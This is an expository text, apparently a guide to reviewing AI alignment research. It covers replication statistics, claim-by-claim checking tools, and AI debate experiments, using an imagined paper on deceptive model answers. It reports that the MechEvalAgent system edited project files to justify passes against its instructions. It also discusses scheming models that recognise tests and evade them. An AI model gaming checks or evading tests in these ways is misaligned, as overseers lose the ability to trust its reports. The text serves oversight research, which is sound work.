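A rerun of an alignment experiment will rarely return exactly the same number. In the imagined paper, the trained model gave deceptive answers to 20 of 400 prompts, or 5%. Suppose a rerun gives 28, or 7%. The reviewer can divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance:

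difference / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of prompts. For a rerun at 7%:

0.02 / √(0.05 × 0.95/400 + 0.07 × 0.93/400) = 0.02 / 0.0168 ≈ 1.2

Chance alone produces a gap of more than about two standard errors only 5% of the time, so a rerun result of 7% is compatible with the reported 5%. If the rerun instead gives 48 deceptive answers, or 12%, the gap is 0.07 / 0.0196, or about 3.6 standard errors, which chance is unlikely to explain.

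A rerun at 7% would be compatible with the original rate but would not show that the two rates are equal, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 point lower than the original to 5 points higher. A rerun at 12% would not refute the whole paper, since 12% is still well below the 20% measured before training. However, the method would have reduced deception by 8 points rather than 15.

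The calculation treats the two samples as independent. If both runs used the same 400 prompts, the reviewer can get a better answer by comparing them prompt by prompt. Suppose 10 answers changed from honest to deceptive and two changed the other way, which also takes the total from 20 to 28. If only chance were at work, changes in the two directions would be equally likely. The test is:

(10 − 2) / √(10 + 2) ≈ 2.3

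This gap is large enough to suggest a real difference, although the first calculation gave only 1.2. If 28 honest answers had become deceptive and all 20 originally deceptive answers had become honest, the result would again be about 1.2 (8 / √48). The total number of deceptive answers is the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs the saved answers to tell the cases apart.

Neither calculation allows for differences between training runs. If the agent retrains the model using the same method but a new seed, it may get a somewhat different model. Suppose five new training runs give rates of 4%, 5%, 7%, 11% and 13%. The reported 5% is then a plausible result for a single run, but the average is 8%, and a team that trained only once could not have known that its result was better than average.

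### Obstacles in alignment experiments

A company may withdraw the model a team used, or update it without changing its name. If the team trained the model on the company's servers, outsiders may then be unable to repeat the training or generate new answers. They can still examine the saved answers and recount the labels. Running the method on a different model would be a useful replication, but a different result would not show that the original number was wrong.

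The AI judge may change as well, and a rerun could then give a different rate even if the trained model behaved exactly as before. The reviewer can separate the two effects by having the new judge label the old answers:

| Answers | Judge | Labelled deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 20 (5%) |
| Original | New | 44 (11%) |
| Rerun | New | 48 (12%) |

In this example, changing the judge accounts for six of the seven points. The reviewer still has to find out which judge is right, and should start by reading the original answers on which the two disagree. The reviewer should also have the new judge label the answers from before training. If the rates before and after training are both higher with the new judge, the drop may be about as large as the team reported.

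Rerunning an experiment can give different results even when nothing has changed, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. The same model can answer a prompt honestly once and deceptively the next time. If an experiment has 400 prompts, generating ten answers to each would show which results are stable and reduce the effect of chance in sampling. It would not be equivalent to testing 4,000 prompts, because the result would still depend on the same 400 questions.

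Computing costs may rule out a full rerun. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) notes that PaperBench has a lighter version because the full evaluation is slow and expensive. The lighter version grades the code without running it, so a high score does not show that the code would reproduce the reported result. Hu and colleagues kept their own benchmark manageable by accepting only papers that took less than two hours to reproduce.

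A reviewer with a limited budget can begin with the checks that need the least compute. Counting the saved labels needs almost none, and having a judge label the 800 saved answers again should need little. Generating new answers requires the trained model, so authors should release it if they safely can. Training the model again usually comes last because it needs the most compute.

The agent can also shorten the training. Kim, Wilf and colleagues did this for some of their experiments, after checking that the short versions still distinguished correct code from incorrect code. A short run could show that the imagined paper's training script crashes or loads the wrong examples. But if a run with a tenth of the training gave a rate of 9%, the reviewer would not know whether the full run would reach 5%.

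## Checking a paper claim by claim against collected evidence

When an AI referee doesn't mention a claim, the reviewer can't tell whether it checked the claim and found nothing wrong or never checked it. Claim-by-claim checking gives each major claim its own verdict and lists the evidence for it, so the reviewer can also see which claims still lack evidence.

### How FactReview reaches a verdict

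Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, describe a system that checks machine-learning papers in five steps:

1. Extract the claims. A language model lists the claims that affect the paper's contribution or the validity of its findings. It records where each claim appears, the conditions that limit it and the evidence needed to assess it. If parts of a statement need different evidence, the model splits them into separate claims.
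2. Search the literature. If a paper claims to be the first to do something, the system looks for the closest earlier work and describes what overlaps and what is still new.
3. Check derivations and design. For a theoretical claim, the system looks for the step that establishes the conclusion or fails to. For an experimental claim, it asks whether the reported comparison supports the conclusion. If the claim credits an effect to one component of a method, the system requires a controlled comparison.
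4. Inspect the code and run some of it. The system finds the code that corresponds to the claim and plans an experiment that could settle it within a fixed budget. It can repair the software setup but must not change the method or the evaluation.
5. Assign a status. Fixed rules convert the evidence into one of four labels, and the model that writes the report has instructions to keep that label.

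The four labels are:

- Supported: the evidence backs the whole claim under the conditions the paper states.
- Flawed: the evidence demonstrates an error.
- Questioned: there is a specific reason to doubt the claim, but no demonstrated error.
- Unverified: there is too little evidence to decide.

FactReview does not recommend acceptance or rejection.

An earlier version of the paper used different labels and a benchmark of 463 claims from 35 papers. The evidence contradicted only about three of those claims (0.6%), so the benchmark barely tested whether the system could recognize a false claim. The latest version adds harder material, including rejected conference submissions and papers written by AI.

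### When a run counts as evidence

A program can run without errors and still test something other than the claim. FactReview therefore accepts a run as evidence only if the dataset, the metric and the model all match those in the claim.

Suppose a paper claims that a lie detector catches 90% of the lies told by a large model. An agent without enough memory to run that model might test a smaller one and get 60%. This result would not contradict the claim, and a result of 95% would not confirm it, because the claim is about the large model. The metric matters just as much as the model, because if 95 of every 100 test answers are honest, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate but catches no lies.

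FactReview obtained valid execution evidence for only 8 of the 28 papers that had code. For the other 20, it had to base its verdicts on the text, the literature and a reading of the code.

With the earlier version, nine of 20 papers with code initially produced no usable evidence. Four failed during software setup and two while the code was running. In two more, the system could not obtain the right metric, and in one it could not match the output to a claim. After repairs, two of the nine did produce usable evidence.

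Execution evidence seems to be worth the effort when it is available. In the earlier version, removing it changed the labels of 17% of claims, more than removing any other single source of evidence did. However, the main text describes this figure as the share of labels that changed, while an appendix describes it as a loss of accuracy, and a label can change without becoming less accurate.

The latest version costs about $3.20 per paper in model calls, so a reviewer's time is still by far the larger expense.

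### How much evidence a Supported label should require

A reviewer who trusts a Supported label may stop checking that claim, so the most dangerous mistake is to give the label to a bad one. Yue and colleagues measure how often this happens, and how many good claims the system recognizes:

false support = flawed or doubtful claims labelled Supported / all flawed or doubtful claims

coverage = sound claims labelled Supported / all sound claims

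The system can demand more or less evidence before it labels a claim Supported. These invented figures show the effect on 100 sound claims and 100 flawed or doubtful ones:

| Evidence required | Sound claims labelled Supported | Flawed or doubtful claims labelled Supported | Coverage | False support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 85 | 20 | 85% | 20% |
| Much | 50 | 5 | 50% | 5% |

The stricter threshold stops 15 more bad claims from passing, but leaves the reviewer to check another 35 good ones by hand. A system that labelled every claim Unverified would have no false support but would be useless, so readers need to consider the two measures together.

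FactReview wrongly marked 6.8% of flawed or doubtful claims as Supported, compared with 15.3% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

How often a Supported label is wrong depends on both these percentages and how many of the claims are sound. With the stricter threshold in the table, 5 of the 55 Supported labels are wrong, or 9%. If there were only 20 sound claims and half of them were again labeled Supported, 5 of 15 labels would be wrong, or 33%. A Supported label is therefore less reliable in a weak paper than in a strong one.

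The false-support rate also excludes flawed claims that a system fails to extract. The benchmark scores these claims as Unverified, so a system that overlooks them gets a lower rate.

### Steps that the paper leaves out

Checking a paper claim by claim can miss a decision that appears only in the code. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code from bug reports and published reproduction attempts. They gave 22 models the papers and code, and the best models found 46.7% of the mismatches. The hardest mismatches to find were important steps in the code that the paper did not mention.

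Baumgärtner and Gurevych also manually checked three models' reports on 20 papers. Between 70% and 95% of the reported mismatches were real, but each model found only 41% to 56% of the known ones. A reviewer can check and discard a false alarm, but is falsely reassured when a model misses a mismatch.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, improved on this by searching in both directions. Some agents look for the paper's claims in the code, while others list notable steps in the code and look for them in the paper. GPT-5.4 found 58.7% of the same 92 mismatches with a single agent and 80.4% with this system. Averaged over four models, the largest gain was on steps missing from the paper.

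A simpler two-way search found 75.0% of the mismatches, but its precision was only 74.2%, compared with 91.5% for the single agent. Code contains many details that no paper needs to report. Dude filters them by the paper's subject, which raised precision to 93.7%. For example, code for compressing a model would matter in a paper about memory use but could be ignored in many others.

FactReview starts from the paper's claims, so it may also miss steps the paper doesn't disclose. A reviewer who uses it should separately ask an agent to list the decisions in the code that could affect the results and find where the paper reports each one.

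### A test on interpretability research

The test closest to alignment research is in *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). Its system, MechEvalAgent, evaluates research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour. The system compares a project's claims with its code, reruns the experiments and tests whether the findings hold for new models or data.

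The researchers tried MechEvalAgent on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. Human judges using the same checklists found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others.

One of the extra failures was in a project that reported a correlation of 0.66. The rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. The human judge noticed no problem. In another project, it was the human judge who noticed that a figure presented as an average across tasks came from translation alone.

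Three of the paper's authors served as the human judges, with only one assessing each project. Some disagreements were over how to interpret the checklist, such as whether repeated code counted as redundant, so the 51 extra reports cannot all be treated as confirmed flaws. But access to the code clearly mattered, as agreement with the judges was above 80% for the full system and averaged about 45% for versions that had no access to the code or could not run it.

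In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts nearly eliminated the problem. A reviewer should still give an agent a copy of the code and compare it with the original afterwards.

### What FactReview added to human review

Yue and colleagues also tested whether their system helped people. Ten graduate students reviewed 36 papers, producing 36 reviews in each of three conditions. The figures are averages per review, and the last column is calculated from the other two:

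| Condition | Issues found | Minutes | Issues per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.6 | 95.6 | 3.5 |
| With Codex | 7.1 | 33.7 | 12.6 |
| With FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 | 22.7 |

With FactReview, the students found 68% more issues in about a quarter of the time. This is much better than the result of the Brodeur trial, where AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors than teams working without AI.

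The number of issues found per hour rose by a factor of about 6.5, mostly because the students worked 3.9 times as fast. They found 1.7 times as many issues. A poor review can also have a high rate. Someone who lists three obvious problems in five minutes and then stops has a rate of 36 issues per hour.

The rate also doesn't measure how many issues the students missed. The benchmark includes 60 papers with complete lists of claims, and its totals imply that these papers average at least 23 flawed or doubtful claims each. If the papers in the reviewer study were similar, even the students with FactReview found fewer than half of the issues.

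The most important missing figure is the number of false findings that assisted reviewers accepted, which neither the paper nor its appendices report. The study counted only findings that matched an issue in the answer key. Suppose the average review contained five false findings with FactReview and one without it. The numbers in the table would not change, but precision would be 65% with FactReview and 85% without it.

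The students who used FactReview spent an average of 2.6 minutes per matched issue, including time spent reading the paper. That may be enough to confirm that a table contradicts the text, but it is very little time to check a derivation or trace a result through unfamiliar code.

The answer key may also have favoured FactReview, because FactReview's own pipeline proposed the candidate claims for it. If a student working alone found a real flaw in a claim that the pipeline had overlooked, the flaw would not count. Students with FactReview's report read about claims chosen by much the same process that supplied the key. But this would not explain FactReview's lower false support, because any claims in the key that Codex failed to extract counted as Unverified, which would have lowered Codex's false support.

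FactReview's reports were ready before timing began, so the measured times leave out the wait for them. The system would have to run for more than 71 minutes to cancel the saving in elapsed time, and the reviewer could do something else while it ran. FactReview therefore probably saves time for reviewers like these, although how much is uncertain.

Senior experts might gain less from the report than these students did. The study gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for these results, and with only ten participants, a few unusually fast or careful people could have had a large effect on them.

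The earlier version of the paper described a different reviewer study, in which FactReview's report and a summary figure cut reviewers' average time from 50.6 to 21.3 minutes. The share of major claims that the reviews addressed rose from 86.9% to 98.9%. This higher share is weaker evidence of accuracy than the number of issues found, which the latest study counts, because the report gives reviewers a list of claims to address and a review can address a claim but wrongly accept it.

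### Two claims from the imagined paper

The imagined paper about deceptive answers might make these two claims:

- Claim A: "The judge labelled 80 of 400 answers deceptive before training and 20 after it."
- Claim B: "Our method makes the model more honest."

Claim A is about a measurement, which an agent can check by running the released evaluation script on both versions of the model, with all 400 prompts and the original AI judge. Suppose it gets 78 deceptive answers before training and 23 after. The dataset, metric and model all match the paper's, and the small differences from the reported counts could easily be due to chance, so the claim is Supported. If the agent had used only the first 50 prompts or a different judge, the run would not count, and without other evidence the claim would be Unverified.

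Rerunning the script cannot settle claim B. Whoever runs the design check should notice that the judge may be counting refusals as honest answers. That is a specific reason for doubt, so the claim is rated Questioned. Once someone has read the 60 answers behind the drop and found that 48 are refusals, as in the earlier example, the claim as written is rated Flawed.

The other part of Claim B is that the method caused the improvement. This part would still be Questioned even if all 60 answers had become truthful, because the team trained no comparison model. Splitting the claim in two keeps the lack of evidence about the cause visible, even when there is good evidence that the model changed.

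| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A: the judge's counts fell from 80 to 20 | A matching rerun gives 78 and 23 | Supported |
| B, first part: the model is more honest | 48 of the 60 changed answers are refusals | Flawed |
| B, second part: the method is the cause | No comparison model | Questioned |

The reviewer should compare the system's list of claims with the paper's abstract and conclusion, because the system assigns no status to claims it did not extract. For example, if the conclusion says the model is now safe to use without supervision and the list omits that claim, the reviewer should add it.

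Searching from the code back to the paper may show, for example, that the script discards every prompt to which the model gives a very long answer, and that the 400 prompts are the ones left. The reviewer would then need to see the discarded answers too.

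## Staging a debate over a disputed claim

A reviewer who has a critic's objection and a list of evidence may still not know whether to accept a claim, because the authors might have a good reply. In a staged debate, one AI advocate is assigned to make that reply, another presses the objection, and the reviewer acts as judge. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one advocate, who may have been assigned the wrong answer.

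### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people could not judge unaided. The game works like this:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states its answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information. One system's win is the other's loss.

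In one of their examples, two systems called Alice and Bob recommend a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses. Each reply has to deal with the one before it until the dispute reaches a point the judge can assess, so the judge never has to compare everything about the two places.

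The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false account consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent has to find only one contradiction. Irving and colleagues did not assume this is always true, and said experiments would have to determine whether it holds in each setting.

In theory, a debate can settle questions too large for the judge to answer alone. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,048,576 (2²⁰), and the judge can only add and check whether one number is prime. The answer is 82,025, but Alice says 82,026. She must then give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of these must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

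Computer scientists can state this more generally. Let *q* be the question, *x* Alice's statement, *y* Bob's reply, and *H* the judge's verdict, which is 1 if Alice wins. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can be sure of winning if:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

The first debater wins if she has a statement that no reply can defeat. Each further round adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply" to this condition. A judge who can only check a single answer can handle the class of problems called NP. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes on the final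 question.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which an AI judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and each had to name its digit first, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit. The debaters could not fake a pixel, which matters because a judge who cannot check for invented evidence has only the two sides' accounts to go on.

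A reviewer would have existing models argue about one paper, but debate's inventors intended it for training new models through many debates. Most experiments also assign each debater a side, whereas the original game lets both give the same answer or admit that they don't know.

### Judges who could not read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judges could not. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer, and two copies of GPT-4 Turbo each defended one of them:

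1. Both debaters wrote an opening argument of up to 150 words without seeing the other's.
2. A program compared their quotations with the story and marked the exact matches as verified.
3. The debaters read each other's arguments and wrote a second one, then a third.
4. The judge read the transcript, chose an answer and gave a level of confidence.

In a consultancy, one copy of the model defended an answer and responded to questions. The answer was wrong in about half the sessions. The consultant's arguments could be twice as long as each debater's, so that judges had about as much to read as in a debate.

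Twenty-one people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They chose the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test with other questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind every wrong verdict to find the causes. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the consultant to reveal the evidence against its answer. A debate opponent has a reason to reveal that evidence, but does not always find it. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations.

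In experiments with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were, for example by having a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the most convincing. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Reviewers therefore have reason to be careful with a single fluent AI opinion, although an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to defend a wrong answer.

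Letting human judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate, but the verdicts they were more confident in were more often correct. When the researchers set aside verdicts with less than 75% confidence, the judges were 94% accurate on the 65% of questions that remained. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier study with human debaters, judges also gave probabilities, so that they could indicate when they had learned little from a confusing debate.

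The judging took more than a thousand hours in total, but this figure does not reveal whether debates took longer than consultancies.

The experiment showed that a debate can pass on information from a text the judge cannot see. In earlier research, people who could read the stories got 89% of similar questions right, and Khan and colleagues expected readers to do at least that well on their questions. Judging a debate was therefore about as good as reading the story. That is impressive for judges without access to the text, but it is little evidence of how much a debate would help someone who can read it.

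### Judges who lacked knowledge

A reviewer who has the paper may still lack specialist knowledge, and may have strong opinions about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position by recruiting 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to assess 121 claims about the disease. The AI advocates ran on GPT-4o and could cite reference sources, and the judges could question them during three rounds. Each judge gave a verdict before the first round and another after the last.

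Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views, who ended at 71% with debate and 56% with consultancy. Sceptical judges ended at 69% with debate and 64% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

The average for consultancy combines sessions where the consultant was right with sessions where the consultant was wrong. The published figures imply that judges were right about 84% of the time in the first group and about 37% of the time in the second. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, and the judge kept that answer in only 49% of them. A critic model that raises a false objection to a sound paper could mislead a reviewer in much the same way.

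A task took about 11 minutes on average, but Rahman and colleagues give this as a single figure for both procedures.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and synthetic embryos. In one case, judges had to decide whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and then given up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three rounds of up to 100 words each. Each participant judged one session and was told not to look anything up.

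Of the 92 people who judged a debate, 38 were right beforehand (41.3%) and 53 afterwards (57.6%). Nineteen switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and four did the reverse. Of the 80 people who spoke to a consultant, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time. With 92 people, a score of 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The final scores for debate and consultancy are about 1.2 standard errors apart. The changes in accuracy differ more clearly, by about 2.1 standard errors, but the debate group started with a larger share of wrong answers to correct. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

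| Study | What judges lacked | Accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Access to the story | 60% (separate test) | 78% | 88% | Total hours only |
| Rahman and colleagues | Expert knowledge | 61% before consultancy, 63% before debate | 60% | 70% | One average for both procedures |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 51% before consultancy, 41% before debate | 49% | 58% | Not an outcome they compared |

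Carro and colleagues grouped judges of the same debate into threes after the fact and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight brought it to 65.3%. Accuracy barely changed when people discussed a debate with each other (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Two or three reviewers judging the same debate should therefore record their verdicts separately before they talk.

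AI judges benefited less consistently. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the large models already knew most of the facts and so had little to gain. Small models may be poor at weighing the arguments. A reviewer who saves time by having a small model pick the winner may therefore get a worse verdict than the model would have given without the debate.

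### Arguments whose wrong step nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. Real AI systems have limited computing power, so a liar may be able to build what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which contains a wrong step that the opponent cannot find. The judge cannot find it either, and the liar may not know where it is.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses the example of testing whether a number is prime. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false.

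Bob can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its divisors, and finding them would take an ordinary computer far too long. If the rules require him to challenge one range, he can only guess, with a 1% chance of picking the false claim. Otherwise he challenges a true one and loses. The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because an honest argument with 100 correct steps would look the same.

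A reviewer would not have to follow such strict rules and could accept Bob's test as evidence. Similarly, a counterexample can show that a theorem is false before anyone finds the mistake in its proof. The problem is more serious when the judge also cannot assess the opponent's reason for doubt, for example because it depends on patterns in thousands of experiments.

Theorists have changed the rules of debate to give honest debaters a better chance. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras consider an honest debater with limited, rather than unlimited, computing power and a judge who does even less work. The honest debater can win if the question has a step-by-step solution of manageable length, with steps that a person could check. Many research questions have no known solution of that kind.

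Prover-estimator debate addresses obfuscation more directly. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to identify which is false. The prover then challenges an estimate it considers wrong, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

In the example, Bob could give each of Alice's 100 ranges a 99% chance of containing no divisor. Alice doesn't know which range contains one, so she cannot pick out the estimate that is badly wrong. For the other 99 ranges, Bob is off by only one percentage point. If the 100 claims were independent, the chance that all were true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge would have little reason to accept that the number is prime.

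The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps is not stable even if every step is true, because estimating each step at 99% would bring the conclusion down to 37%. The honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, perhaps one with fewer essential steps or several independent lines of support, and a true claim may not have one.

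These protocols also need a judge who can reliably answer the small questions at the end of the debate. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that dishonest debaters can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and an experiment in which AI debaters learned to do this with an AI judge.

### A debate about the refusals

Suppose a critic of the imagined paper has objected that the AI judge counts refusals as honest answers, and the reviewer has not yet read the answers behind the drop from 80 deceptive answers to 20. The debate could address whether the 60 answers that lost the deceptive label are now mostly truthful or mostly refusals. That is a better question than whether deception fell or refusals rose, because both could have happened.

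The reviewer gives two copies of a capable model the paper, the code and all 800 saved answers. One copy, the defender, has to argue that most of the 60 are truthful, and the other, the challenger, that most are refusals. They get three rounds of 100 words each. Every factual statement must cite something the reviewer can open, such as a numbered answer, a line of code or a table, and a script checks each quotation against the files. Either side may also say that the evidence does not settle the question.

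In the first round, the defender cites answer 17. Before training, the model falsely said it had tested a program, and after training it admitted it had not. The challenger cites answer 212, which is now only a refusal, and the instruction that gives the judge just two labels.

In the second round, the defender points out that the model also refused some prompts before training, and cites a search that finds 25 refusals in the earlier file. The challenger runs the same search on the later file and finds 73.

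In the third round, the defender objects that the search counts any answer containing a phrase such as "I can't help". The defender cites answer 305, which opens with that phrase but then answers truthfully. The challenger accepts this example and cites four other answers that contain only a refusal.

All the citations are accurate, but the reviewer still doesn't know which side is right. If 12 of the answers are truthful and 48 are refusals, each advocate has more than enough genuine examples for three rounds. A question about how often something happened needs a count or a random sample, unlike many of the questions about stories in Khan's experiment, which a single quotation could settle.

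The reviewer therefore ends the debate by ordering one test. Before it begins, each advocate has to predict the result. Someone then puts the 60 answers in random order, without the judge's labels, and the reviewer sorts them:

| | Truthful | Refusal | Still deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's prediction | At least 40 | At most 15 | At most 5 |
| Challenger's prediction | At most 15 | At least 40 | At most 5 |
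| Result | 12 | 48 | 0 |

The challenger was right, and most of the apparent improvement in honesty came from refusals. Reading all 60 answers takes an hour at a minute each. The reviewer could instead decide in advance to read a random sample of 20. If 16 of those were refusals, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 94%, enough to conclude that most of the 60 were refusals.

Some tests are less decisive. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a mathematical study of debate, treats an experiment as an easy but possibly unreliable substitute for knowing the true answer. The reviewer might then mistake a skilful lie for a truthful answer, particularly if the question concerns something the reviewer cannot verify. In a good test, the two advocates predict clearly different results and the reviewer can trust the measurement.

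A critic model working alone could also have led the reviewer to this test. A debate is more useful when the objection is false. In the earlier example, the critic wrongly claimed that the script cut answers short, and the reviewer had to disprove it. In a debate, the paper's defender would have had a reason to do so.

### How far the results apply to research papers

The experiments by Khan, Rahman and Carro all used questions with two possible answers and a known truth. Many disputes about alignment papers have neither. In a debate over whether 400 short prompts are an adequate test for deception, for example, both advocates could be partly right. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) makes the related criticism that the usual test questions in scalable oversight research are "arguably unrepresentative" of the difficult problems that will need oversight.

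Both assigned sides can also be wrong. If the AI judge had missed a new style of lie, the 60 answers in the imagined paper might be neither truthful nor refusals. A reviewer who had asked only whether they were truthful or refusals could declare a winner and miss the real flaw. The column for answers that were still deceptive guards against this. A reviewer who doesn't know all the plausible explanations should look for more before staging a debate.

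How much debate helps also depends heavily on whether the judge can read the paper. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which found that debate did not consistently beat answering directly when an AI judge had the same information as the debaters. They also summarize *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), in which the AI judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer, as a reviewer can. In that study, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An expert reviewing a short paper in their own field may therefore gain little from a debate.

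Even so, a reviewer with access to everything may not have time to read it. At a minute each, the imagined paper's 800 answers would take more than 13 hours to read, and a real project may release far more material. Debaters that can search all of it have an advantage over the reviewer similar to the one in Khan's experiment, and they can point to the few answers or lines of code that matter. Debate could plausibly help here, but this is an inference from experiments with stories.

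Some systems already have AI agents argue about research. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) describes RoundtableReview, in which AI reviewers challenge and revise each other's comments on a paper before reaching a collective decision. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that carries out research and has an Optimist, a Skeptic and a Methodologist discuss the results before it writes them up. In both systems, the agents have different roles, but none is assigned to defend a false answer, and AI systems do the judging. Their subject matter is closer to that of peer review than the stories and factual claims used in other experiments, but neither paper measures whether a debate helps a human reviewer.

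A more elaborate procedure may not be better than an ordinary conversation with a model. The extra assistance tested in *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave people no overall advantage. Debate also takes time. Three rounds with 100 words from each advocate come to only 600 words, but the reviewer also has to frame the question, check the citations and carry out the test. A fair trial would give reviewers full access to papers with planted errors and compare debate with a single critique and with spending the same extra time reading the paper.

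## Reviewing arguments, proofs and research judgement that no rerun can settle

The debate over the imagined paper ended when the reviewer sorted 60 answers and counted the refusals. Many disputes about alignment research can't be settled by counting. A threat model, which describes how an AI system might come to cause harm, often concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A definition of deception can be more or less useful, but no measurement will show that it is correct. If a team tests honesty with 400 short prompts instead of a week of unsupervised work, reviewers can't tell by rerunning the experiment whether it was the right one to run.

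### How far experiments can help with conceptual work

Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. He places it at the opposite extreme from "number go up" domains, where progress means improving a score, such as how rarely a model cheats. Experimental science falls in between.

Carlsmith classifies research by how other people can evaluate it, regardless of how abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because it made predictions that physicists could test. A reviewer of a theoretical alignment paper can therefore start by asking which of its claims predict something about existing models.

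Carlsmith argues that automating experimental alignment research would help with conceptual alignment research. AI systems that matched the best human experimenters could run large numbers of experiments on review methods, for example to learn when debate helps a judge. They could also study the systems that produce conceptual research. If researchers understood a model's internal workings and how its behaviour generalises from questions they can check to questions they can't, they would have some reason to trust its arguments. People already judge colleagues partly by whether they are honestly trying to do good work. Carlsmith admits that review methods are harder to test on philosophical questions, which have no answer key.

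The most serious objection, from Bowkis and colleagues, is that training AI systems to do research that humans approve of would not ensure that they judge reliably, the first time, whether a powerful AI system is safe. Science often corrects its mistakes through repeated attempts. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and the field gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. But a mistaken judgement that a powerful AI system is safe might come to light only after its developers had deployed it, when it could be too late to correct.

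Correct results can also lead to a wrong conclusion when they are combined. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a scheming model (one that pursues a hidden objective). If the tests are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But if all three rely on the model being unable to recognize a test, and there is a 5% chance that it can and passes them all, the chance of missing it is at least 5%. That is at least 50 times as high, even if every paper reports its test accurately. Bowkis and colleagues think existing scalable oversight methods have no good way to deal with shared errors like this.

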